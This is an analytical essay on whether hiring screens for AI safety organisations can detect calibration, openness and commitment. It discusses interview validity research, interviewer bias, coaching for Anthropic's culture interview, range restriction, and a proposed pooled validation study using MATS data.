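*The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) combined 245 correlations from studies of 86,311 people and found that structured interviews predicted performance better than unstructured ones. A widely cited 1998 review put the correlation with job performance at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered these figures to 0.42 and 0.19. On the new figures, someone who scores in the top half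 on a structured interview has about a 64% chance of being in the top half on job performance, compared with about 56% for an unstructured interview and 50% by chance.

The revision mostly concerns a statistical adjustment. Staff hired for interviewing well all have high interview scores, and correlations shrink when scores are alike, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. But Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that about 80% of the studies interviewed existing employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of the interview being studied. Their scores were therefore not much more alike than applicants' scores, and the usual adjustment was too large.

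Oh, Le and Roth replied that scores can sometimes vary much less among current staff than among applicants. Sackett and colleagues accept this, but they found a large effect only when the interview correlated above 0.70 with the method that originally selected the staff and the employer had hired one applicant in ten or fewer. They think this combination is rare. It may be less rare at a company such as Anthropic, which rejects most applicants and gives everyone a culture interview that is close to a veto. Researchers who tested a similar interview on its current staff might underestimate how well it works on applicants.

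*Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists, reports that structured interviews may now be the strongest single predictor, ahead of intelligence tests. That is a good reason to prefer a structured interview to a chat, but it doesn't show that a structured interview can detect calibration or openness.

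### What the average leaves out

The 0.42 is an average, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of validities for structured interviews run from 0.18 to 0.66. A structured interview at the bottom of that range is no better than the average unstructured one. Part of the spread may be because some organisations design their questions and train their interviewers more carefully than others.

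Interviews also differ in what they try to detect. One of the published replies, *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), stresses that a method of assessment differs from the quality it assesses. An interview is a method, like a written exam, and evidence that written exams predict success at university wouldn't show that a written exam can measure kindness. Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025), in *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*, examined how validity varies with the quality an interview assesses.

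McDaniel and colleagues found that situational interviews predicted performance best, followed by job-related interviews and then psychologically based ones. An interview about a candidate's openness could easily fall into the last group. An employer would do better to have candidates do a task the job requires, such as judging two conflicting studies. Sackett and colleagues found that the best predictors generally sampled the work itself or were otherwise specific to the job, and that general personality measures did worse.

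The studies also used overall job performance as the outcome, and researchers often didn't record what that included. A supervisor might reward a researcher for finishing on time and overlook one who admits that the team's main result is wrong. Supervisors also disagree with one another. In one meta-analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite, the reliability of performance ratings was 0.61 for ordinary staff and 0.46 for managers. If managers are harder to rate because their work is harder to observe, the same would be true of a research lead who chooses their own projects.

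Interviews also show people at their best. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when they make a full effort for a short time, from typical performance, which is what they do over months. In the 1980s, the US Army watched soldiers do set tasks, such as repairing a broken radio, and ticked off each correct step. Most soldiers presumably tried hard while someone was watching. Most candidates can treat an opposing argument fairly for 45 minutes, but the employer wants to know how they will respond when a new paper contradicts two years of their work and nobody else has read it.

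### Mistaking agreement for good reasoning

An interviewer judging a candidate's reasoning has to decide whether an argument is good, and people are poor at this when they care about the conclusion. Choosing interviewers who score well on an open-mindedness questionnaire is unlikely to solve this, because such scores mostly didn't predict myside bias in the experiments that Stanovich and Toplak review. The participants weren't trained interviewers with a marking guide, so the bias could be smaller in a real interview.

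Even a small bias matters when few candidates pass. Suppose interviewers mark reasoning out of 100, and the marks are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. An interviewer unknowingly adds five points for candidates who share their view of AI risk. With a pass mark of 70, about 31% of the candidates who agree will pass, compared with 16% of equally good reasoners who disagree. With a pass mark of 80, the figures are about 7% and 2%. An interview meant to select for good reasoning therefore selects partly for agreement, and this effect grows as the pass mark rises.

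The bias can also affect the questions. Candidates B and C disagree about how much developers will learn from faults in weak AI systems, and neither has given any evidence. An interviewer who agrees with C may accept C's view without question, then ask B three hard questions. B will hesitate and admit ignorance more often than C, and the interviewer will record this accurately. A structured interview reduces this problem if it fixes the follow-up questions in advance, as well as the opening ones.

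It is sometimes reasonable to judge reasoning by its conclusion. A maths teacher who knows that the answer is 12 is right to look for an error in working that ends in 15. But nobody knows the right probability of an AI catastrophe this century, so interviewers who mark down B's reasoning because of its conclusion are relying on their own guess.

### Marking the reasoning without the conclusion

The most direct remedy is to hide the candidate's conclusion from the assessor, though the assessor can usually infer it from the argument. A colleague could transcribe the answer, delete the probability, and give the rest to someone who wasn't in the room. But if the candidate argued that deception will appear early enough to correct, that reader can tell the candidate isn't very worried.

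It works better to ask every candidate for two short arguments, one that the risk is high and one that it is low, without telling the marker which one the candidate believes. If the marker still adds five points to any argument that the risk is high, every candidate gets the same five points and the ranking doesn't change. The exercise also shows whether candidates can state a view they reject, which is part of being serious about a danger they doubt. However, a good debater can argue both sides well without ever changing their mind.

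Employers can also score specific points, such as whether the candidate named a result that would change the estimate and whether the candidate's numbers fit together. This leaves much less room for bias than asking whether the reasoning was good, because two people who disagree about AI can usually agree on these points. Someone still has to judge whether the result the candidate named is a sensible one.

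Another remedy is to pair a worried interviewer with a sceptical one and average their marks. If each adds five points for agreement, the biases cancel out. If the worried interviewer adds eight points for C and the sceptic adds two for B, averaging reduces C's unfair advantage from eight points to three. The two should write down their marks before they talk, because the junior one may otherwise defer to the senior one. A team that has hired for agreement may have no sceptic and would have to borrow one.

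The closest evidence for mixed panels comes from assessment centres, where employers watch applicants do simulated work. According to a 1987 meta-analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite, ratings predicted performance better when the assessors included both psychologists and managers than when they included only one of these groups. Those assessors differed in profession, not in opinions about a contested question, so the result is only suggestive. The case for the other remedies is based on how the bias works, not on trials with job applicants.

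### Learning to give the right answer

Even a fair and careful interviewer can be fooled. Psychologists don't fully understand why situational questions predict performance. Applicants may be saying what they would really do, or only what they know they ought to do, and *Why Do Situational Interviews Predict Performance?* examines which it is. The difference hardly matters for many jobs, since a waiter who knows how to calm an angry customer can probably do it. But it matters a great deal for openness, because nearly everyone knows they should welcome criticism and many still don't.

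*The Effect of a Dilemma on the Relationship Between Ability to Identify*, a study of situational interviews, is about applicants' ability to work out what an interviewer is scoring. A good dilemma makes this harder because the candidate must choose between two respectable options. For example, an interviewer might ask what the candidate would do if they found a probable flaw in the team's main result a week before a funding decision. They could be candid and tell the funder now, or take two weeks to check the flaw first. Rehearsing the "right" answer is less useful here because the candidate can't easily tell whether the employer prizes candour or care.

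Questionnaires are easier to fake than conversations, because nobody asks a follow-up question. An applicant who reads "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" knows which end of the scale to tick. Studies of current employees may not show this faking, since people who already have the job have different reasons to exaggerate.

Faking may harm honest applicants more than the employer. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and a questionnaire measures openness perfectly when they answer honestly. Thirty of them, who are as open as the rest on average, exaggerate enough to raise their scores by one standard deviation. If the employer hires the top ten, about seven will be exaggerators. An honest applicant's chance of a job falls from 10% to about 4%, while an exaggerator's rises to about 23%. The people hired are still about 1.55 standard deviations more open than the average applicant,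 compared with 1.75 if everyone had been honest. But the employer has also unintentionally selected people who exaggerate, a poor trait in someone who will report whether an AI system is safe.

### The coaching trade around Anthropic

Coaching firms publish free guides to Anthropic's culture interview and sell practice sessions for it. Several of them tell candidates to show doubt.

One of the firms is Interviewing.io, whose guide, *Anthropic’s Interview Process & Questions*, says it is based on conversations with Anthropic engineers. It says many candidates fail the values round and advises candidates to be "skeptical, not a fanboy". According to the guide, a candidate answering genuinely may start in the wrong place, correct themselves and show real uncertainty, while a rehearsed answer is neat and emotionally flat. Candidates who read this can rehearse the signs of a genuine answer too.

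Pelaez, writing for another coaching firm, IGotAnOffer, recommends "a healthy level of skepticism" in *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)* and warns that looking too perfect can count against a candidate. The guide tells readers not to sound scripted, but also to use the firm's five-step framework for telling stories and to practise setting the scene in 30 seconds with a timer. Exponent's *Anthropic Culture Guide* tells candidates to build a "story bank" that includes times they were wrong and changed their mind. An interviewer testing openness would ask for those same stories.

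These firms profit if candidates believe the interview is difficult and mysterious, so their accounts deserve some suspicion. But they are probably right on this point, since Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company.

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, updated in July 2025, encourages candidates to use its AI model, Claude, to research the company and practise their answers. It also suggests asking Claude what Anthropic values in candidates. Candidates can't use AI in live interviews unless the company says so, but they can still memorise answers that a model wrote beforehand. Anthropic also uses Claude to develop interview questions, so candidates can ask the same model to guess them.

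The Decoder, summarising Bloomberg Businessweek, says that some applicants spend an average of $4,600 on coaching, which current OpenAI and Anthropic employees provide anonymously. Bloomberg's figure covers only successful users of a single service, so it is unclear how much candidates generally spend. The service probably supplied the figure, since it would know what its customers paid, and it benefits if candidates think such spending is normal. The figure also isn't evidence that coaching works, because it leaves out people who paid and failed.

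Candidates could sensibly pay that much even if coaching barely helped. Aline Lerner, the founder of Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises a salary by $200,000, Axios reports. With that difference in salary, $4,600 of coaching pays for itself in a year if it increases the chance of getting the job by 2.3 percentage points. So the spending reflects how much the jobs pay, and is little evidence of whether anyone can learn to pass the interviews.

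Pelaez claims a hundredfold return by comparing about $500 of sessions with a $50,000 rise in pay. This assumes that every customer gets the job and that none would have got it without the sessions. If the sessions raised the chance of an offer from 10% to 12%, they would be worth about $1,000 in the first year, twice their cost.

The coaches may also know less about the culture round than customers assume. Interviewing.io sells sessions with an Anthropic engineer, but its own guide says that non-technical interviewers run that round. Smaller nonprofits may have fewer coached applicants, because their salaries wouldn't repay the cost of coaching. Applicants can still read the job adverts, and some of these state exactly which attitudes the nonprofit wants.

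### Which answers are easiest to fake?

**A stated belief** is the easiest to rehearse. An applicant who knows that an organisation worries about AI can say "30%" as easily as "2%". Follow-up questions help, since candidate A couldn't explain the 30%, but a few evenings of reading would prepare an applicant to answer them. Interviewing.io's reading list for Anthropic consists of three essays and a long interview with Dario Amodei.

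Applicants used to find it harder to fake doubt, because they had to guess that an employer wanted it. Suppose 30% of applicants are open-minded, and that 80% of those criticise the company when asked, compared with 30% of the others. Someone who offers a criticism then has a 53% chance of being open-minded. If coaching raises the two figures to 90% and 75%, the chance falls to 34%, close to the 30% for all applicants, and the question is almost useless. The question may also penalise a candidate who has thought hard about the company's approach and agrees with it, because they now have to invent an objection.

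An interviewer can make good reasoning harder to fake by continuing the discussion after a candidate's first criticism. If the candidate says that Anthropic speeds up a race it warns about, the interviewer can give the company's best defence and ask which step is wrong. The interviewer can then offer a bad criticism, for instance that nobody should test models for dangerous abilities because the tests create the danger. Candidates who have only learned to sound sceptical may agree with it.

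Anyone can claim commitment by telling an interviewer that they would be content to see the share price go to zero. Evidence of a past sacrifice is better, because a former colleague can confirm that the candidate gave something up by turning down a job or reporting a problem. But this evidence favours people who had something to give up and could afford to lose it. Turning down a well-paid job is much easier for someone with savings than for someone with debts and two children.

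**A scored forecast** is the hardest to fake, provided that the employer supervises the candidate. Charm doesn't change the score, and a candidate who can't copy a market price or an AI system's answer can improve it only by forecasting better. Employers should therefore welcome practice at forecasting, because it improves the skill being tested. Practice at looking doubtful may improve only the appearance of doubt, although a candidate who reads both sides to prepare might end up with real doubts.

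| Signal | Cost of faking it | What a coach can supply | What makes it harder to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | Almost nothing | The wanted answer and the standard arguments | Little, if the candidate has read the arguments |
| Display of doubt | Low | A criticism, a story of changing one's mind, a hesitant manner | Defending the company, then offering a bad criticism |
| Commitment answer | Almost nothing | The wanted answer | Past sacrifices that a referee can confirm |
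| Scored forecast | High under supervision, low at home | Real skill, or a price to copy | Supervision and questions that no market covers |

The forecast is also the weakest evidence of whether a candidate cares what AI does, since a professional gambler could score just as well. Employers still have to rely on the interview and referees to judge that.

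## How could an organisation check that its screen works?

An employer can check whether its interview scores predict job performance by comparing them with how well the people it hired later work. Interviewers have to score every candidate before the hiring decision, because scores they write down afterwards tend to fit that decision. The employer then needs a measure of each person's work after a year or more, and enough people that chance doesn't hide a relationship between scores and performance.

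### Outcomes worth recording

An employer who screens for calibration can check the screen against forecasts that staff make at work. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, describes how Open Philanthropy collected and scored such forecasts. Staff who recommended a grant could attach predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would reach a milestone within a year, and later mark them true or false. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743. The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Events that staff had called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though that group contained only eight predictions.

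These records are less useful for comparing one person with another. Staff chose what to predict and usually scored their own predictions, so someone could look accurate by picking easy questions or reading unclear results generously. An employer could fix this by asking everyone some of the same questions and having a colleague score the predictions.

An organisation can check openness with a different record. At the start of a project, a researcher writes down which result would make them drop or redesign it. A year later, a colleague checks whether that result appeared and what the researcher did.

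To measure seriousness, an employer can compare the errors people find in their own work with those that reviewers find. Suppose Ana reports six mistakes in her results and reviewers find two more, while Ben reports one and reviewers find four more. Ana caught 75% of the known errors and Ben caught 20%. A raw count would be misleading because a careless researcher has more errors to find.

An employer can also log the concerns staff raise against a manager's view, and later ask someone outside the team to judge whether each was reasonable. Such concerns are rare, though, and someone who raises two serious ones a year on average will raise none in about one year in seven.

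The employer should choose its main outcome in advance, because different outcomes can give different results. The most detailed public figures come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with AI safety researchers. MATS (2026) is a website with 31 analyses of how the fellowship selects people. It is presented as MATS's own work, but MATS doesn't appear to have announced it and much of the text reads as if an AI system wrote it, so the figures need some caution. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans correlated at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. The reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with whether fellows later published anything. An employer who collected three such outcomes and reported only the most flattering one could make a useless screen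 look good.

### Why a manager's rating can mislead

A manager's overall rating is the easiest outcome to collect, but managers may give higher ratings to people who agree with them. Suppose ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unrelated to beliefs, and managers unknowingly add five points for the half of their staff who share their view of AI risk. Agreement will then correlate at about 0.24 with the ratings, even if it has no connection with the quality of people's work. That is higher than the 0.19 that Sackett and colleagues estimate for unstructured interviews, so the employer would conclude that its agreement screen worked.

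Splitting the rating into parts may not help. MATS mentors rate fellows on skill in their subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single underlying factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, compared with about 25% if they had been unrelated. Fellows who scored well on research also tended to score well on mission alignment. The best researchers may be the most committed, but mentors who form one general impression and rate everything to match would produce the same pattern.

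An employer can reduce the problem by giving specific pieces of work to an assessor who doesn't know the author's views or interview scores.

### What a working screen would gain

If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of applicants score on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying that by the correlation between the score and later performance gives the expected gain in performance from hiring them. With a correlation of 0.2, the average hire performs 0.35 standard deviations better than the average applicant, and better than about 64% of applicants. With a correlation of 0.4, the gain is 0.70 standard deviations, and the average hire performs better than about 76% of applicants.

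The gain shrinks when the employer can't be so selective. If it hires the top half of applicants instead of the top tenth, using a score with a correlation of 0.2, the gain is only 0.16 standard deviations. The gain also shrinks if the employer already uses a skills test that picks out many of the same people.

Schmidt (1998) points out that the value of a selection method also depends on how much performance varies. If everyone would do the job equally well, no screen could help. An extra 0.35 standard deviations is therefore worth more in a research lead than in a job where most people perform alike, because a research lead's choice of projects can make years of work valuable or worthless.

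### Why one small organisation can rarely measure it

Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when it doesn't. To detect a correlation of *r*, the number of people they need is roughly

*n* = [2.80/(½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)))]² + 3.

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for the 80% power. The formula gives about 85 people for a correlation of 0.3 and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2. An organisation that hires ten people a year would need more than eight years to hire 85 people and more than nineteen to hire 194, and it would have changed its interview questions long before then.

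Checking the screen on a smaller group can be worse than not checking it. If the true correlation between scores and outcomes is 0.2 and an organisation compares them for 20 people, it has about a one in five chance of finding a negative correlation, which could lead it to abandon a screen that works.

Small samples can also make a screen look better than it is, especially if someone tries many measures at once. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used a list of facts and scores from applications to explain mentors' later ratings. For 55 fellows in the ninth cohort, the list accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings. But the list had about nine items, and nine columns of random numbers would account for about 17% on average.

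### The people an employer never hires

The calculation above assumes that the employer sees outcomes for people with every kind of score. In fact it sees them only for the people it hired, whose scores are all high and therefore much alike. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If *k* is the standard deviation of scores among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants, a true correlation of *r* shrinks to

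*rk*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²).

When an employer hires the top 10% on the score, *k* is about 0.41. The table shows the effect.

| True correlation | Average gain from hiring the top 10% (standard deviations) | People needed if scores vary fully | Correlation among those hired | People needed among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 194 | 0.08 | about 1,100 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 85 | 0.13 | about 475 |
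| 0.4 | 0.70 | 47 | 0.18 | about 250 |

An employer that relies heavily on a good screen will find it hard to confirm that it works. Anthropic, for example, hires enough people to run a large study alone, but it almost never hires anyone who fails its culture interview, so it can't learn how those people would have performed.

Researchers can adjust for this but, as with the studies of interviews, the result depends heavily on the adjustment. In an older estimate that Sackett (2023) discusses, adjusting for range restriction and unreliable performance ratings raised the correlation between intelligence tests and job performance from 0.28 to 0.51. An employer who keeps the scores of rejected applicants can at least measure how much selection narrowed the range of scores.

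Selecting on several qualities at once causes a subtler problem, which may affect the best-known finding from MATS. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined a coding test in three cohorts. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among admitted fellows, in groups of 57 to 71, the correlations between coding score and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS concludes that the selectors should give the test less weight or drop it.

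The figures don't quite show that coding ability is useless. Someone admitted with a weak coding score probably had another strength, such as an excellent research record, which could raise their rating as much as weak coding lowered it. A safety organisation that admits sceptics only when they are brilliant would have the same problem. Its sceptics would outperform its believers, and it might wrongly conclude that scepticism makes people better researchers.

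The cleanest solution is to hire without using the score. Organisers of an effective altruism group at Yale did something close to this with a student fellowship. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, they report that after two years they had found no evidence that their interview scores predicted how engaged fellows became. They then admitted everyone they interviewed, which would let them compare scores and engagement across the whole group. However, they measured engagement after the fellowship, which is very different from good judgement in a job.

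A small organisation can measure reliability on its own, because every applicant provides data and it doesn't have to wait a year for outcomes. If two people independently mark 40 applicants and their marks correlate at 0.8, the true correlation probably lies between 0.65 and 0.89. If the marks barely correlate, the organisation can drop the score immediately.

### Checks that organisations have published

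No employer in AI safety, intelligence analysis or grantmaking appears to have published a comparison of applicants' beliefs or dispositions with their later job performance.

MATS has data on a screen for agreement about AI risk. It asked applicants for summer 2026 to rank risks from AI, and scored each from 0 to 100 on how closely the ranking matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth made it onto a mentor group's ranked list, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. It recommends keeping the question as "a cheap and effective screen". But when the analysis came out in May 2026, the programme had only just begun and mentors had not rated anyone's work, so it could show only that the score predicted whom reviewers would choose. That could mean that people who know the field well make stronger applicants,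 or that reviewers prefer applicants who think as they do.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* provides slightly more evidence, from an earlier cohort. Reviewers had scored applicants on AI safety motivation, research independence, publication record and technical execution. Together, these four scores explained about 18% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of 59 fellows. The page doesn't separate the contribution of motivation. Mission alignment was also one of the four things mentors rated, so some of the link could come from reviewers and mentors liking the same opinions.

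The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism community, analysed its own hiring in *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?* (AK. and Ben_West, 2022), which covered 492 applicants for eight roles. Applicants who had read one of three well-known books on the movement had 2.8 times the odds of passing the first sift, after adjusting for their other involvement. However, the managers who ran the sift could see the answers about involvement, and passing it does not show how well anyone later worked. The analysis also covered a trial task, which is closer to real work, but it counted applicants whom interviewers had rejected before the task as having failed it.

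Even a score that predicts something may not measure the quality it is named after. A similar student group at the London School of Economics found that its application scores had moderate predictive value. A reader commenting on *LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted* suggested that the marks for "open-mindedness" or "commitment" might really have reflected how readily people gave in to social pressure.

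### A study that several organisations could run

No small organisation hires enough people to check its screen alone, so several would have to pool their results. They would start by agreeing on one scoring sheet. In *Hiring a couple of lessons*, a recruiter at CEA advises hiring managers to write down which traits they expect to predict success at a job's specific tasks, ideally registering the list in advance, and then to judge applicants only on those traits. *Hiring Retrospective*, by ERA, a research fellowship on existential risk, recommends that one person mark every applicant's answer to the same question, which keeps the standard more even than having each marker take whole applications.

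The sheet would have separate scores for agreement and dispositions. The agreement score could compare a candidate's beliefs with the organisation's, as MATS did with its ranking of risks. The disposition score could cover, for example, whether candidates name a result that would change their estimate. Different people should give the two scores, so that a marker who likes a candidate's conclusions doesn't raise both.

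Half the organisations would then seal the agreement scores for a period and hire without looking at them, while the other half would seal the disposition scores. They would later swap, because otherwise range restriction would make whichever score they kept using look worse than the one they had sealed. A campaign group could leave out its spokespeople, who have to believe what they say in public.

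A year after each person's start date, assessors who hadn't seen the scores would record the outcomes. Measuring from the start date matters because some results take time. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that 62% of fellows whose latest cohort was the sixth had published, compared with 14% for the ninth, mainly because the earlier fellows had had about two years to publish instead of six months. The analysts should also compare people only with others in the same organisation and type of job, since one organisation's assessors may be stricter than another's.

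Suppose twenty organisations each hire ten people a year, and each score goes unused for 100 of those 200 hires. If a fifth of those hired leave before their outcomes are measured, the study needs about 243 hires per score to detect a correlation of 0.2, which would take two and a half years. An unreliable outcome measure would make the study longer. With a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14, and the study would need twice as many people. The study also needs to follow up people who leave, because those who disagreed with their managers may be the most likely to go.

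Finding out which score predicts better is harder still. If the true correlations are 0.3 and 0.1, and the scores are unrelated, it takes about 360 people with full information on both. The study could therefore detect a large difference in how well agreement and dispositions predict, but would probably miss a small one.

MATS could test its agreement score with fewer partners, or none. If it selected two cohorts of 120 fellows without anyone looking at how applicants ranked the risks, it would have about 240 people to study. The mentors' ratings would be a weak outcome measure, for the reasons above, so someone else would have to assess the research.

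The interviews would have to stay the same throughout the study, and AI makes that difficult for take-home tests. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a take-home test that more than 1,000 candidates completed for Anthropic's performance engineering team, which hired dozens of them. He has had to redesign it because new AI models could solve it. Each redesign makes old and new scores hard to compare, so a study of such a test would have to start again.

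The extra marking would take little time: five hours of staff time per hire, if an organisation interviews five candidates for each hire and the sheet adds an hour per candidate. Sealing a score that works would be a greater loss. If agreement correlates at 0.2 with performance, an organisation that would have hired its top 10% on that score loses up to 0.35 standard deviations of expected performance on each hire while the score is sealed. It loses nothing if agreement doesn't predict performance. An organisation that is confident in its screen therefore has the most to lose by joining, but its results may also be the most informative.

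Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because a shared file on what applicants believe could become a blacklist. A university or other outside body could hold the data, replace names with codes and publish only combined results. But codes alone won't protect people in a small field. MATS used anonymised data but published the average rating of only five fellows who had a reference from a government or policy organisation. A colleague who knew who those five were could learn roughly how mentors rated them.

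Applicants should know before the interview that some of their answers are for research and won't affect the decision, and they should be able to refuse. Staff need a similar promise that nobody will use their forecasts or admitted errors to set their pay, or they will make only safe forecasts and stop admitting errors.

The organisations should also check whether either score rejects some groups more often than others. US federal guidelines on selection tests aim to prevent discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Their section *Cooperative studies*, as it stood in the US Code of Federal Regulations in early 2026, encourages employers to run validity studies together. If a joint study meets the guidelines' standards, an employer doesn't need separate evidence unless something about its situation is likely to change the result. But a small field may have too few people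 in some groups to compare. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found broadly similar outcomes by gender across cohorts, but small numbers and missing answers limited what it could find about race, even with around 2,200 applicants in the latest round.
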